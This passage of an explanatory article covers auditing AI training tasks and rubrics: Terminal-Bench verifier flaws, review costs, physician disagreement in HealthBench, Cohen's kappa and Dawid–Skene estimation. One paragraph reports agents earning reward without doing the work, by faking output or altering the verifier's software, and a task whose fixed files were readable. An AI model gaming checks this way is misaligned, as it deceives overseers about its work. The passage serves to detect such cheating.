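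The third blind spot is a verifier that accepts only the author's own solution. One task required setting Linux file permissions so that only certain people could perform certain operations. Some tests tried the operations, and others inspected the permission settings directly. Bercovich wondered whether slightly different settings would also work, in which case the second group of tests would reject correct solutions. His Windows XP task may have had the same flaw. Its verifier checked for the `tb-admin` account by searching the disk for the account's picture, which appears only if certain setup scripts run during installation. An agent that created the account another way could have followed the instruction and still failed.

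One way to check for this is to temporarily name the author's method in the instruction. If an agent still fails with that guidance, the verifier is probably at fault. If the agent passes, the verifier accepts that method, but it might still reject other correct methods.

The last mistake, rewarding form over substance, is a particular risk with rubrics. In *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job*, Auriel Wright, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, contrasts two rubrics for a contract. An engineer who has read about contracts for an afternoon asks whether the contract exists, has the expected sections, is formatted correctly, contains text and falls within a word limit. A law partner with 15 years' experience asks whether the indemnification clause, which settles who pays for certain losses, limits liability properly. The partner also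 checks the choice of governing law, looks for payment terms the other side could dispute, and asks whether a ban on working for competitors is enforceable in the relevant state.

A contract for an employee in California could pass all five of the engineer's checks and still include a ban on working for competitors that the state's courts would refuse to enforce. Wright warns that a model trained on the engineer's rubric will learn to produce work that impresses outsiders but would embarrass a professional. Or it might learn nothing, since a competent model would nearly always pass all five checks.

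Wright's rubrics are an illustration, and she gives no measurements. The partner's rubric is also harder to apply. A program can count words, but a grader has to know the law to decide whether a clause limits liability "appropriately". Even two partners might disagree, as the physicians who wrote criteria for HealthBench sometimes did. This difficulty may be why people without legal training write checks like word counts. A vendor that hires the partner also needs a grader who can apply the partner's criteria.

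### Reading failed attempts

Like Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench looks for tasks that strong models fail, which tends to raise the share of flawed tasks among those it accepts. To guard against this, people check why the models failed. Romero Calvo and colleagues say that a task is kept only if the agent failed because of a real gap in its abilities, not because of unclear instructions or a broken environment.

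Bercovich runs a task in batches of five attempts and looks for what the failures have in common. In one case, GPT-5 kept opening `nano`, an interactive text editor, and could not work out how to use it. That is a real weakness in the model, but it reveals little about the skill a task was meant to test. He also asks task authors to state in advance what the hard part will be. If the attempts fail at a different point, the author has to change the instruction, the environment or the claim about what makes the task hard.

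Bercovich considers it "usually fishy" when several failed attempts reach the same wrong answer, and the audits of other test sets support him. Two other warning signs are a pass rate that swings after a tiny change, such as a newly installed library, and a reference solution that simply states the answer. In a task about diagnosing a fault, a fair solution would first run the commands that reveal the fault, as the agent must.

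Reviewers also need to read successful attempts, because an agent may have cheated. Bercovich helped to build an automatic test in which models try to earn the reward without doing the work. They succeeded on more than 15% of the tasks in five public collections. Some agents faked the output, and others altered the software that the verifier relied on. A version 2.0 task called `fix-git` had a simpler flaw. The corrected files were already in a folder that the agent could open, and the verifier checked only the files' contents. The organisers had run a cheating agent on every task, but the flaw remained.

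Language models can do some of the review, but Bercovich still wants a person to look at the tasks. One AI judge called an instruction inadequate because the verifier assumed that a person was less than three metres tall. He has also seen task authors use AI to answer an AI reviewer's comments, which made the tasks worse as each round of changes satisfied another item on a checklist.

Reading agents' attempts at a task won't reveal a flaw that no attempt runs into. When there is a hard target for solve rates, everyone involved is also tempted to describe an unfair failure as a weakness in the model. A reader with no stake in the task's acceptance would be a better judge of such failures, especially at companies that advertise how many tasks they contributed.

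### A check before training

A laboratory or vendor could combine these practices into a five-step check, with the cheapest steps first. The last three costs in the table assume that experts cost $100 an hour, a task takes two hours to solve, and models attempt it 15 times.

| Step | Flaws it catches | Flaws it can miss | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference solution passes | impossible tasks, broken environments | a wrong key that the verifier shares | minutes of computing |
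| An empty attempt fails | verifiers that accept anything | verifiers that accept faked or partial work | minutes of computing |
| A second expert solves the task from the prompt alone | wrong keys, missing requirements, verifiers that accept only the author's method | mistakes common in the field | about $200 |
| Several models attempt it | tasks that are too easy, tasks no model solves | the reason for each failure | about $180 |
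| Someone reads the attempts | unfair failures, cheating | flaws that no attempt met | about $250 |

Abundant AI, a data vendor, requires the first two steps in *Task Criteria*, its guide for reviewers. The company aims for installation in under two minutes and tests in under three, so the steps take little time. But they are easy to pass, even for a task with a wrong answer. If the pharmacist who wrote 0.4 in the answer key had built an environment, the reference solution would have answered 0.4, the verifier would have accepted it, and an empty attempt would have failed.

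An environment that passes once may still be unreliable. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Wright describes a simulated sales system that sometimes returns data from several minutes earlier. The agent acts sensibly on the old data, loses the reward and learns to avoid the correct procedure. When an environment's failure rate exceeds 5%, Wright would fix the environment before blaming the model. If an agent makes 20 calls to a system and each fails 1% of the time, about 18% of attempts will hit a fault. A laboratory would need 59 runs without a fault to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% go wrong.

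The fourth step costs about $177 a task for three models, based on Snorkel AI's listed costs for running leading models on the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4,700, Grok 4.7 cost $3,700 and GPT-6 Astra cost $3,300, with five attempts per task for each model. An extra run in which a model tries to cheat would add $50 to $70 a task. The fifth step costs $250 if reading an attempt takes ten minutes, which is a guess, and long attempts would take longer.

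The whole check would therefore cost about $700. If a flawed task wastes all of the $2,400 that Mechanize estimates for computing, and the check catches every flaw, the check saves more than it costs when more than 29% of tasks are flawed. Audits of public training sets found that 25% to 62% of tasks were flawed, though private sets may differ. The check is worth more if flawed tasks also harm the model's training, or if the author can repair a task that would otherwise be wasted.

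Having a second expert solve each task independently becomes the hardest step to afford as tasks grow. Version 3.0 rejects anything an average undergraduate could finish in a few days. If a specialist needed three eight-hour days, an independent solve would cost $2,400, as much as the computing it protects. This may be why Bercovich asks only that a reviewer be able to solve the task. He defines a task as well specified if two experts who read the description would write verifiers that accept the same solutions. This suggests a cheaper check, in which the second expert writes a verifier from the instruction alone and the vendor runs the author's solution through it. A disagreement would expose a hidden requirement, though this check would not catch every wrong answer.

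Vendors could also save money by skipping the independent solve when several models have passed in different ways and a reader has confirmed that the models did the work. Experts could then spend their time on tasks that models rarely or never solve, where earlier audits found that flaws were most common.

### Does a stricter check produce better models?

Crawford, who works at Snorkel AI, a company that sells training data, described an experiment that sorted tasks into accepted and rejected groups. Accepted tasks had to be achievable, non-trivial and functionally correct, with a reliable environment. Snorkel then trained the same model on each group, using the same number of tasks and the same computing budget. The model improved by about 1% with the rejected tasks and about 6% with the accepted ones.

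This is a vendor's claim about the product it sells. Crawford did not name the model, the test or the measure, or say whether the figures were percentage points. The groups also differed in difficulty. In earlier runs with other models, agents made twice as many tool calls on accepted tasks and passed them less often. Since "non-trivial" was one of the conditions, some of the gain may have come from harder tasks rather than sounder ones.

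Zhang and colleagues' experiment with SWE-Gym is better evidence because they matched the difficulty of the two sets. Their gain of under three percentage points supports Snorkel's claim about the direction of the effect but suggests that the effect is smaller, at least for a small model and a public training set.

An audience member asked Crawford whether a model trained on both groups together could learn despite the bad tasks. He had no result for that experiment. The question matters because a laboratory that buys tasks in bulk will usually get a mixture of good and bad ones. Zhang and colleagues' unaudited set was such a mixture, which may be one reason they found a smaller difference than Snorkel did.

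A model trained mostly on impossible and trivial tasks would barely change, so the 1% gain from Snorkel's rejected tasks looks more like wasted computing than the damage Wright warned that broken environments cause. The average could still include some of both. Neither experiment tested the steps of the check separately. A laboratory could do so by training one copy of a model on tasks that had passed only the two automatic steps and another on equally difficult tasks that had passed all five.

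## HealthBench: rubrics when physicians disagree

A program can usually check the state of a computer, as Terminal-Bench's verifiers do, but not whether a chatbot gave a worried parent good advice about a child's fever. For HealthBench, a public test that OpenAI released in May 2025, physicians wrote lists of criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and a language model applies them to each answer. Physicians also applied some of the criteria themselves, and two physicians often reached different verdicts on the same answer.

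HealthBench is a test set, so its agreement rates may not hold for private training rubrics. But developers do train models on rubrics of this kind. For example, *ConRub-Med* (2026) uses rubrics that several models agree on to reward answers to medical questions, then tests the trained model on the hardest part of HealthBench.

### Physicians, criteria and weights

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries and covered 49 languages and 26 specialties, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Software generated some of the conversations, and people trying to make models fail produced others. OpenAI then selected the more difficult ones. The physicians helped to define the criteria, wrote the rubrics and checked the automatic grading, as The National Law Review's *HealthBench* describes. Their range of experience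 makes the test relevant to more patients but gives them more to disagree about, since a physician in Nairobi and one in Boston may have different drugs, guidelines and hospitals in mind.

The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each has a weight between −10 and +10 points, with negative weights for faults. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, illustrates the scoring with a 45-year-old woman who has diabetes, fears needles and asks about starting insulin. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why she might need insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. The score is the total divided by the 22 positive points available. An answer that earns all 22 scores 1, but if the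 grader decides that it also invented clinical information, it scores 14/22, or 0.64, so one disputed verdict can lower the score by more than a third.

*GAPS* (2025), which builds medical rubrics from clinical guidelines, criticises HealthBench because its physicians gave no reason for ranking one criterion above another. A reader can't tell from the rubric why monitoring is worth 7 points and reassurance 6. Written reasons would help reviewers spot arbitrary weights, but would take up more of the physicians' time.

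Replacing model-written criteria with experts' criteria made automatic judges about 27% more accurate, according to a finding cited in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics. But a model could write the criteria for almost nothing, so a cheaper compromise is for a model to draft them and physicians to correct them. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) used this method to adapt 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. Specialists kept the model's proposal for 81% of the criteria and rewrote only 4% from scratch.

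Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 general ones, about matters such as when to send someone to emergency care, apply to many. Physicians checked these, and agreement on them was strong, according to Inspect Evals. HealthBench Consensus, a separate version of the test, consists of the 3,671 conversations that have at least one general criterion. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI search summaries, and general criteria made up about 15% of the total.

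OpenAI's later set, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions. At least three physicians judged every example over three phases of review, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

### How often physicians agree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 verdicts that OpenAI collected from 186 of the physicians, each on whether a particular answer met a particular criterion. The verdicts cover 29,511 pairs of answer and criterion, 94% of which had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

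These verdicts cover only the 34 shared criteria, and the data contain none on criteria specific to a single conversation. Physicians had already checked the shared criteria, yet two physicians still often disagreed about whether an answer met one.

Hisada and colleagues' Japanese version shows the same gap between approving a criterion and applying it. Two physicians who had not worked on a conversation read its criteria, and both approved 93.6% of them without changes. When they used the criteria in the same session to grade one model answer per conversation, they gave the same verdict only 75.6% of the time. A vendor that only had a second expert read its rubrics would have missed most of this disagreement, much as the mathematicians who read solutions missed wrong answers.

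OpenAI used a score called macro F1 to measure how closely its automatic grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians. For each verdict, "met" and "not met", F1 is twice the number of cases in which both graders gave that verdict, divided by the total number of times the two graders gave it. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, so a grader can't score well by answering "met" every time. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation, so the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

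Physicians scored similarly in a separate Chinese test, reported in *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs*. Cancer specialists averaged 0.625 against their colleagues' combined ratings, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.601. Scores for physicians from different hospitals differed by up to 0.078, more than three times the gap between the average physician and the model.

### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who say "yes" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

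κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agreed and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "yes". Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two physicians grade the same 100 answers. Each approves 80, and they give the same verdict on 74. By chance, both would approve 64% of the answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both would reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), for 68% agreement. Kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. It is this low because the physicians mostly disagree about which answers to reject. Both approve 67 answers and both reject 7, so of the 20 answers that one physician rejects, the other approves 13.

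The same calculation gives very different results for groups of physicians with similar raw agreement. The figures in the last row come from *When Rubrics Fail*, in which Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted medical errors in model answers and asked pairs of clinical reviewers whether each error would change a diagnosis or treatment.

| What the physicians judged | Share of "yes" verdicts | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
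|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 74% | 68% | 0.19 |
| HealthBench, shared criteria | 77% | 77.5% | 65% | about 0.36 |
| Hisada and colleagues' Japanese version | about 50% | 75.6% | 50% | 0.51 |
| Farrow and colleagues, whether a planted error matters | 80% | 69% | 68% | about 0.03 |

Hisada and colleagues report their kappa, and the kappas for the other two studies are calculated from their published rates. The physicians in Japan agreed slightly less often than HealthBench's, but their kappa is higher because they judged a more even mix of good and bad answers.

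The last row shows a weakness of kappa. The planted errors were meant to be serious, and the reviewers mostly said they were. When almost every case deserves the same verdict, a few disagreements are enough to bring kappa close to zero, so a low value does not mean the reviewers were careless. Kappa is easiest to interpret alongside the share of "yes" verdicts.

Kappa also equals the average gap in training reward between good and bad answers when one physician sets the rewards, the other's judgments are correct, and both approve the same share of answers. In the invented example, the physician setting the rewards would reward 84% of the good answers (67 of 80) and 65% of the bad ones (13 of 20), a gap of 0.19. A rubric with ten criteria gives a stronger signal than a single verdict because some of the differences between physicians cancel out.

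### Slips, missing facts and differences of judgment

Suppose a model tells a parent to give a feverish child fluids and see a doctor if the fever lasts three days, and two physicians disagree about whether the answer "advises urgent care where appropriate". One may have made a slip and overlooked the answer's final line, which says to go to hospital if the child becomes drowsy. The case may be under-specified because the parent never gave the child's age, and a fever that is usually harmless in a six-year-old needs urgent attention in a six-week-old baby. Or both may have read everything and know the age, but differ in professional judgment because one thinks three days is too long to wait.

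These causes need different remedies. A vendor should correct a slip and add the missing age, but it has nothing to correct when two competent physicians would treat the child differently.

If physicians change their verdicts when they grade the same answer again weeks later, at least part of the disagreement between them comes from inconsistency. If random slips caused all the disagreement in HealthBench, each physician would need to slip on about 13% of verdicts to produce the 22.5% disagreement rate, and physicians who graded the same cases twice would also contradict themselves 22.5% of the time. If they contradicted themselves only 5% of the time, slips would explain only about a fifth of the disagreement.

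No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody measured how consistent each physician was. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, abnormal cells that fall short of cancer, they matched their own earlier diagnosis 53% of the time. In another study, pathologists' readings of atypia matched the agreed standard only slightly less often, 48% of the time. Inconsistency could therefore explain much of the disagreement about borderline biopsies, and Borgohain and Mariathas think it might account for 20–40% of the unexplained variation in HealthBench. However, biopsies differ from HealthBench cases, and a physician who changes their mind about a borderline case hasn't necessarily made a careless error.

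The test is easy to run on an automatic grader. Hisada and colleagues found that 7.3% of the verdicts changed when they repeated the grading with everything else the same.

Adding the missing fact tests whether a case is under-specified. The best available evidence is indirect. For HealthBench Consensus, a separate group process had tagged conversations by whether they lacked information or involved a question medicine has not settled. Borgohain and Mariathas compared these tags with the physicians' later verdicts.

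| Type of conversation | Combinations of answer and criterion | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed twice as often when information was missing, but whether the medicine was unsettled made no difference. If supplying the missing facts lowered the disagreement rate in those cases to 13.2%, the rate across all three groups would fall from about 19% to 13%. Borgohain and Mariathas describe the effect as modest because the tags explain only 3.4% of the variation between cases. That figure measures how well the tags predict whether physicians will split on a particular answer, but for a vendor that wants fewer disputes overall, a fall of almost a third would be well worth having.

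The tags do not prove that missing facts cause the disagreement, because conversations that lack information may also have vaguer criteria. A direct test would add the child's age to a random half of the conversations. Sometimes the age is left out deliberately because the model is supposed to ask for it. In that case, the vendor should keep it out and rewrite the criterion as "asks how old the child is".

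The patient's country is often a missing fact too. Hisada and colleagues replaced foreign emergency numbers with Japan's 119 and American blood-pressure categories with Japanese ones. The automatic grader's verdicts changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% through regrading alone.

A vendor can test whether two physicians really differ in judgment by having them discuss the case. If one points to the line about drowsiness and the other immediately agrees, the disagreement came from a slip. If both ask how old the child is, it came from a missing fact. If they still disagree after sharing everything they know, they differ in judgment. The test works only if the physicians write down their verdicts before they talk.

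In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Prognostic Prediction in Cervical Cancer*, two radiologists scored 18 cases separately, then discussed the items on which they differed. Their average scores were 0.826 and 0.823 before the discussion, and the agreed average was 0.807. They must have tended to settle on the lower score. You would expect this if one radiologist pointed out faults the other had missed, but a more senior or insistent colleague could have produced the same pattern.

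Three surgeons who graded answers about hip replacement for *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* also discussed their differences until they agreed. They kept only the final score, so nobody can tell how often or why they disagreed.

Experts can disagree widely even when they use the same rules. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted the same 30 patients into three risk classes using a European scheme. Their weighted kappas against the agreed answers, which give partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. A published scheme leaves fairly little room for differing clinical views, so the clinician at 0.15 had probably misapplied it.

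Individual strictness seems to matter little in HealthBench. Differences in how often physicians approve answers account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians grading within their own specialty did not disagree less either, although the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded. A vendor that dismissed a few outliers would therefore barely reduce disagreement.

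### What a single key can mean

An answer key that records one physician's verdicts partly reflects that physician's own judgment. Suppose physician B and a model each agree with physician A on 70 of 100 answers. The model could agree with B on as few as 40, if the two departed from A on different answers, or as many as 100, if they departed from A on the same ones. Borgohain and Mariathas cite the same range from earlier work on medical AI. The choice of physician could therefore decide whether the model looks excellent or worse than a coin toss.

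Rein's idea that expert agreement sets a ceiling on GPQA scores applies here too. Physicians match one another 77.5% of the time, so a model that matches one physician's key 95% of the time has probably learned some of that physician's habits. Training a model against that key would reward it for personal preferences that other competent physicians do not share.

Some studies now judge graders by this human standard. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) took the majority vote of three senior physicians as the correct verdict. It accepted its automatic grader if the grader's macro F1 was no lower than that of the bottom quarter of the physicians or was statistically consistent with their average. This test is fair to the grader, but it is a low bar if the physicians agree poorly with one another.

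### Options for contested items

A vendor can **drop** every item on which experts disagree, but finding those items means paying at least two physicians to apply every criterion. At one minute per criterion and $100 an hour, a second physician would cost about $81,000 to grade one answer to each of HealthBench's conversations. If the other criteria are as contentious as the shared ones, dropping the contested items would remove more than a fifth of the material. It would also discard items that needed only a missing detail, such as the child's age.

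**Keeping only consensus criteria** is simpler, and OpenAI offers a version of HealthBench that does this. It reduces the risk of rewarding a model for meeting one physician's eccentric criterion. The 34 shared criteria are less detailed, though, because they have to apply to many conversations. Graders can use them to check whether an answer sends the patient to hospital, but not whether it gives the right dose of a particular drug.

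Farrow and colleagues show how much this could matter by removing the criteria that checked specific facts from a set of model-written rubrics. For errors that were hard to spot, the chance that a correct answer outscored its faulty version, counting ties as half, fell from 79% to 66%. Exact ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Rubrics with specific criteria still miss errors that their writers did not foresee. In one of Farrow and colleagues' examples, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored almost the same as the safe version.

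A rubric can also **reward any defensible answer**. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) instructs its rubric-writing model to write criteria that check the reasoning rather than the conclusion whenever a claim is debatable. In the fever example, the criterion could accept either two or three days as long as the answer lists the warning signs. This suits real differences of judgment, but experts must decide where the defensible range ends, and the grader needs more medical knowledge to recognise good reasoning than to find a number. A model might also learn to mention every option and recommend none, so the rubric would also need to require a clear recommendation.

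The most informative option is to **record the spread of opinion**. For *WHBench* (2026), a test about women's health, four to six experts answered each question without seeing one another's answers. A laboratory could collect physicians' verdicts in the same way and give an answer a reward of 0.6 if three of five physicians approved it. Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping the full set of labels because it distinguishes a model that was wrong from one that agreed with the minority.

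A useful spread of verdicts takes more than two physicians. The Spearman–Brown formula from test theory estimates how closely the average verdict of one panel would correlate with that of another panel of the same size. If *r* is the correlation between two single graders, the correlation between two panels of *k* graders is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Using HealthBench's kappa of 0.36 for *r* gives 0.53 for two physicians, 0.63 for three and 0.74 for five. Five physicians cost five times as much as one, so a panel of five makes sense mainly for items on which the first two disagreed.

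A vendor could also try to prevent disputes before grading starts. In *Feasibility of a multi-metric framework for evaluating patient-facing AI communication*, two dental specialists practised on 20 trial answers to agree on what each score meant. Their kappas on the real answers were between 0.78 and 0.85, and a third expert helped settle the remaining disagreements. This training removes disputes about wording with little effort, but it may also lead one specialist to adopt the other's opinions. Kappa would then be high even though the two would have disagreed without the training.

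### Consensus and the majority school

One objection to consensus is that it removes the hard cases and makes the most common school of thought the correct answer. HealthBench's figures only weakly support the first claim. If OpenAI dropped every item on which physicians split, the share of items about unsettled medicine would rise slightly, from 28% to 30%, because physicians disagree less about those items than about conversations with missing facts. This may be because the criteria for unsettled medicine cover whether the answer admits the uncertainty, which physicians who prefer different treatments can easily agree on. However, the figures cover only the shared criteria, and physicians might disagree much more about a criterion that named one treatment.

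The worry about the majority school is stronger. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that relying on expert opinion can build regional biases and individual clinicians' habits into HealthBench, which particularly disadvantages poorer countries. If most of a panel must agree, a practice standard in only a few of 60 countries will usually be outvoted.

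Hisada and colleagues' results suggest that a ranking of models would hardly reveal such a bias. They graded 18 models with both a directly translated rubric and the Japanese one, and roughly nine in ten pairs of models came out in the same order. Yet the translated rubric penalised some answers that were appropriate in Japan, and adapting the negative criteria cut false penalties by 7.1 percentage points. A developer comparing models could tolerate these errors, but a laboratory training on the translated rubric would teach its model to give Japanese patients worse advice.

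Clinical guidelines offer a check from outside the panel, but Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object to treating them as the final authority because people wrote them too. They want developers to use records of treated patients' outcomes, because grading a model against expert opinion makes it hard to recognise one that surpasses the experts. This is a sound long-term aim, but no trial will settle questions such as how best to reassure a woman who is afraid of needles.

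For training, the best compromise is probably to keep specific criteria that one physician wrote and at least one other has applied to real answers, and to save larger panels for disputed criteria. The panels should include physicians from the places where people will use the model. A laboratory could then state the patient's country in the conversation and reward the local standard, which would settle some disputes between schools of medicine by making clear which standard applies.

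### Office work outside medicine

Experts in many occupations disagree about as much as the HealthBench physicians do. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, experts from the relevant occupation compare two or more pieces of work on the same request without knowing whether a person or a model produced them. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. If ties are rare and each expert picks either piece about equally often, chance agreement is 50% and the experts' kappa is about 0.42. That is close to the HealthBench figure, although the tasks are very different.

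Comparing whole pieces of work avoids arguments about weights, such as whether to deduct 2 points or 5 for a missing footnote, but it reveals less about why experts disagree. Two lawyers may prefer different contracts because one noticed an unenforceable clause or because they like different layouts. GDPval asked its experts to write detailed justifications, which would help tell these cases apart.

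Each comparison took an expert more than an hour, so a second opinion costs over $100 at the rate assumed above, while a physician's minute on a HealthBench criterion costs less than $2. With a kappa of 0.42, using panels of three would raise the correlation between panels to about 0.68 and cost more than $300 per comparison.

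## Dawid and Skene's anaesthetists: estimating reviewers' accuracy without known answers

Kappa measures how much two physicians disagree, but not which of them is wrong. High agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because people who make the same mistake also agree. A vendor with many reviewers wants to know how often each one is right, but it rarely has a trustworthy answer key. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each reviewer's accuracy from the pattern of who agrees with whom. Researchers still use it to combine the judgments of crowd workers and, more recently, of language models.

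### The ratings

Dawid and Skene (1979) address errors in patient records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. In their data, five anaesthetists read a standard form about each of 45 patients due for surgery and rated the patient's health from 1 to 4. One anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart, so each patient had seven ratings (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*).

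All seven ratings matched for only 16 of the 45 patients. The anaesthetist who rated the forms three times was inconsistent on 13 patients, though never by more than one category.

Settling a patient's category by majority vote treats every anaesthetist as equally reliable and ignores their habits. The second anaesthetist, for example, put about a third of the patients in category 2 into category 3. A vendor that knew this would treat a 3 from this person as weaker evidence than a 3 from someone else.

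### Error matrices and the algorithm

Dawid and Skene gave each rater an error matrix, a table with one row for each true category and one column for each possible rating. In Pullin and colleagues' re-analysis, the first anaesthetist's row for category 1 is 86%, 10%, 2% and 2%, so this anaesthetist rates a patient truly in category 1 as a 1 about 86% of the time and as a 2 about 10% of the time.

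The method assumes that every patient has one true category, and that raters make their errors independently once that category is fixed. If π*ₖ* is the share of patients in category *k*, and θ*ⱼₖ*(*y*) is the chance that rater *j* gives rating *y* to a patient in category *k*, the probability of a patient's full set of ratings is

Σ*ₖ* π*ₖ* × Π*ⱼ* θ*ⱼₖ*(*yⱼ*).

With the true categories, you could fill in the matrices by counting. With the matrices, you could work out the probable categories. Dawid and Skene had neither, so they used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between the two:

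1. Start with each patient's votes. Patient 3 received three 1s and four 2s, so the starting probabilities are 3/7 for category 1 and 4/7 for category 2.
2. Average these probabilities over all patients to estimate how common each category is.
3. Fill in each rater's matrix by counting ratings, with patient 3 counting as 3/7 of a category 1 patient and 4/7 of a category 2 patient.
4. Recalculate each patient's probabilities. For each category, multiply its frequency by the chance of every rating the patient received, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.
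5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers barely change.

Steps 2 and 3 are the maximisation step and step 4 is the expectation step. Each round makes the observed ratings at least as probable under the current estimates as they were before. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", but it can stop at a solution that is better than those close to it without being the best overall. For this reason, *Spectral Methods Meet EM*, by Yuchen Zhang, Xi Chen and colleagues, describes its performance as hard to justify theoretically.

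Step 4 can overrule a majority. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example with two categories, which we can call "flawed" and "sound", where 20% of tasks are flawed. Two reviewers call a task flawed and a third calls it sound. The first two say "flawed" for 75% and 65% of flawed tasks, but also for 40% and 30% of sound ones. The third says "sound" for 10% of flawed tasks and 80% of sound ones. The product for "flawed" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and for "sound" it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. Despite the 2–1 vote, the chance that the task is flawed is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%.

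The method works well for most of the 45 patients but is less reliable for a few. Pullin and colleagues fitted the same model by Bayesian methods, which start from a mild assumption about the raters and give a range of plausible answers. They found almost no doubt about 40 of the patients, but for four of the other five, their most probable category differs from the 1979 solution.

| Patient | First anaesthetist | Other four | 1979 solution | Bayesian re-analysis |
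|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 3, 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 4, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 36 | 4, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 38 | 2, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 2 |

Patient 2 received five 3s and two 4s, yet the 1979 solution put the patient in category 4. In that solution, the second anaesthetist gave a 3 to all five patients in category 3 and a 4 to all three patients in category 4. The estimated chance of this anaesthetist giving a category 3 patient a 4 was therefore zero, so once they had given patient 2 a 4, no number of 3s from colleagues could put the patient in category 3. The reasoning is circular, because the second anaesthetist's ratings helped put patients 2 and 36 in category 4. Pullin and colleagues avoid this by adding the equivalent of eight imaginary ratings to each row, 60% of them correct, so that no estimated chance is exactly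 zero. A vendor would face the same problem with a reviewer who had seen only three flawed tasks.

### Three reviewers, worked by hand

A simpler case needs no algorithm. Suppose three reviewers each judge the same 100 tasks as sound or flawed. Each reviewer is as accurate on sound tasks as on flawed ones, and the three make their errors independently.

| Verdicts | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 62 |
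| Reviewer 3 disagrees with the others | 20 |
| Reviewer 2 disagrees with the others | 12 |
| Reviewer 1 disagrees with the others | 6 |

Reviewers 1 and 2 agree on 82 tasks (62 + 20), reviewers 1 and 3 on 74, and reviewers 2 and 3 on 68. For each pair, let *c* = 2 × agreement rate − 1, which gives *c*₁₂ = 0.64, *c*₁₃ = 0.48 and *c*₂₃ = 0.36.

Now let *r* = 2 × accuracy − 1 for each reviewer, so that *r* is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra shows that *c*₁₂ = *r*₁*r*₂. Multiplying *c*₁₂ by *c*₁₃ gives *r*₁² × *r*₂*r*₃, and dividing by *c*₂₃ removes *r*₂*r*₃. So

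accuracy of reviewer 1 = ½ + ½ × √(*c*₁₂ × *c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃).

Here 0.64 × 0.48 / 0.36 is 0.853, and its square root is 0.924, so reviewer 1 is right about 96% of the time. The same calculation gives about 85% for reviewer 2 and 76% for reviewer 3. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) uses an equivalent formula.

Scoring the reviewers against the majority would give accuracies of 94%, 88% and 80%, which overrates the two weaker reviewers. Starting from those figures, one round of EM gives 94.0%, 86.4% and 77.2%, and a second gives 94.4%, 85.9% and 76.7%. Further rounds slowly approach the formula's answer. With the formula's accuracies, if flawed and sound tasks are equally common, reviewer 1 has a 59% chance of being right on each of the six tasks where the other two disagree with them. If only 20% of tasks are flawed, reviewer 1's lone verdict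 of "flawed" is right 27% of the time, so a vendor also needs to know how common flaws are.

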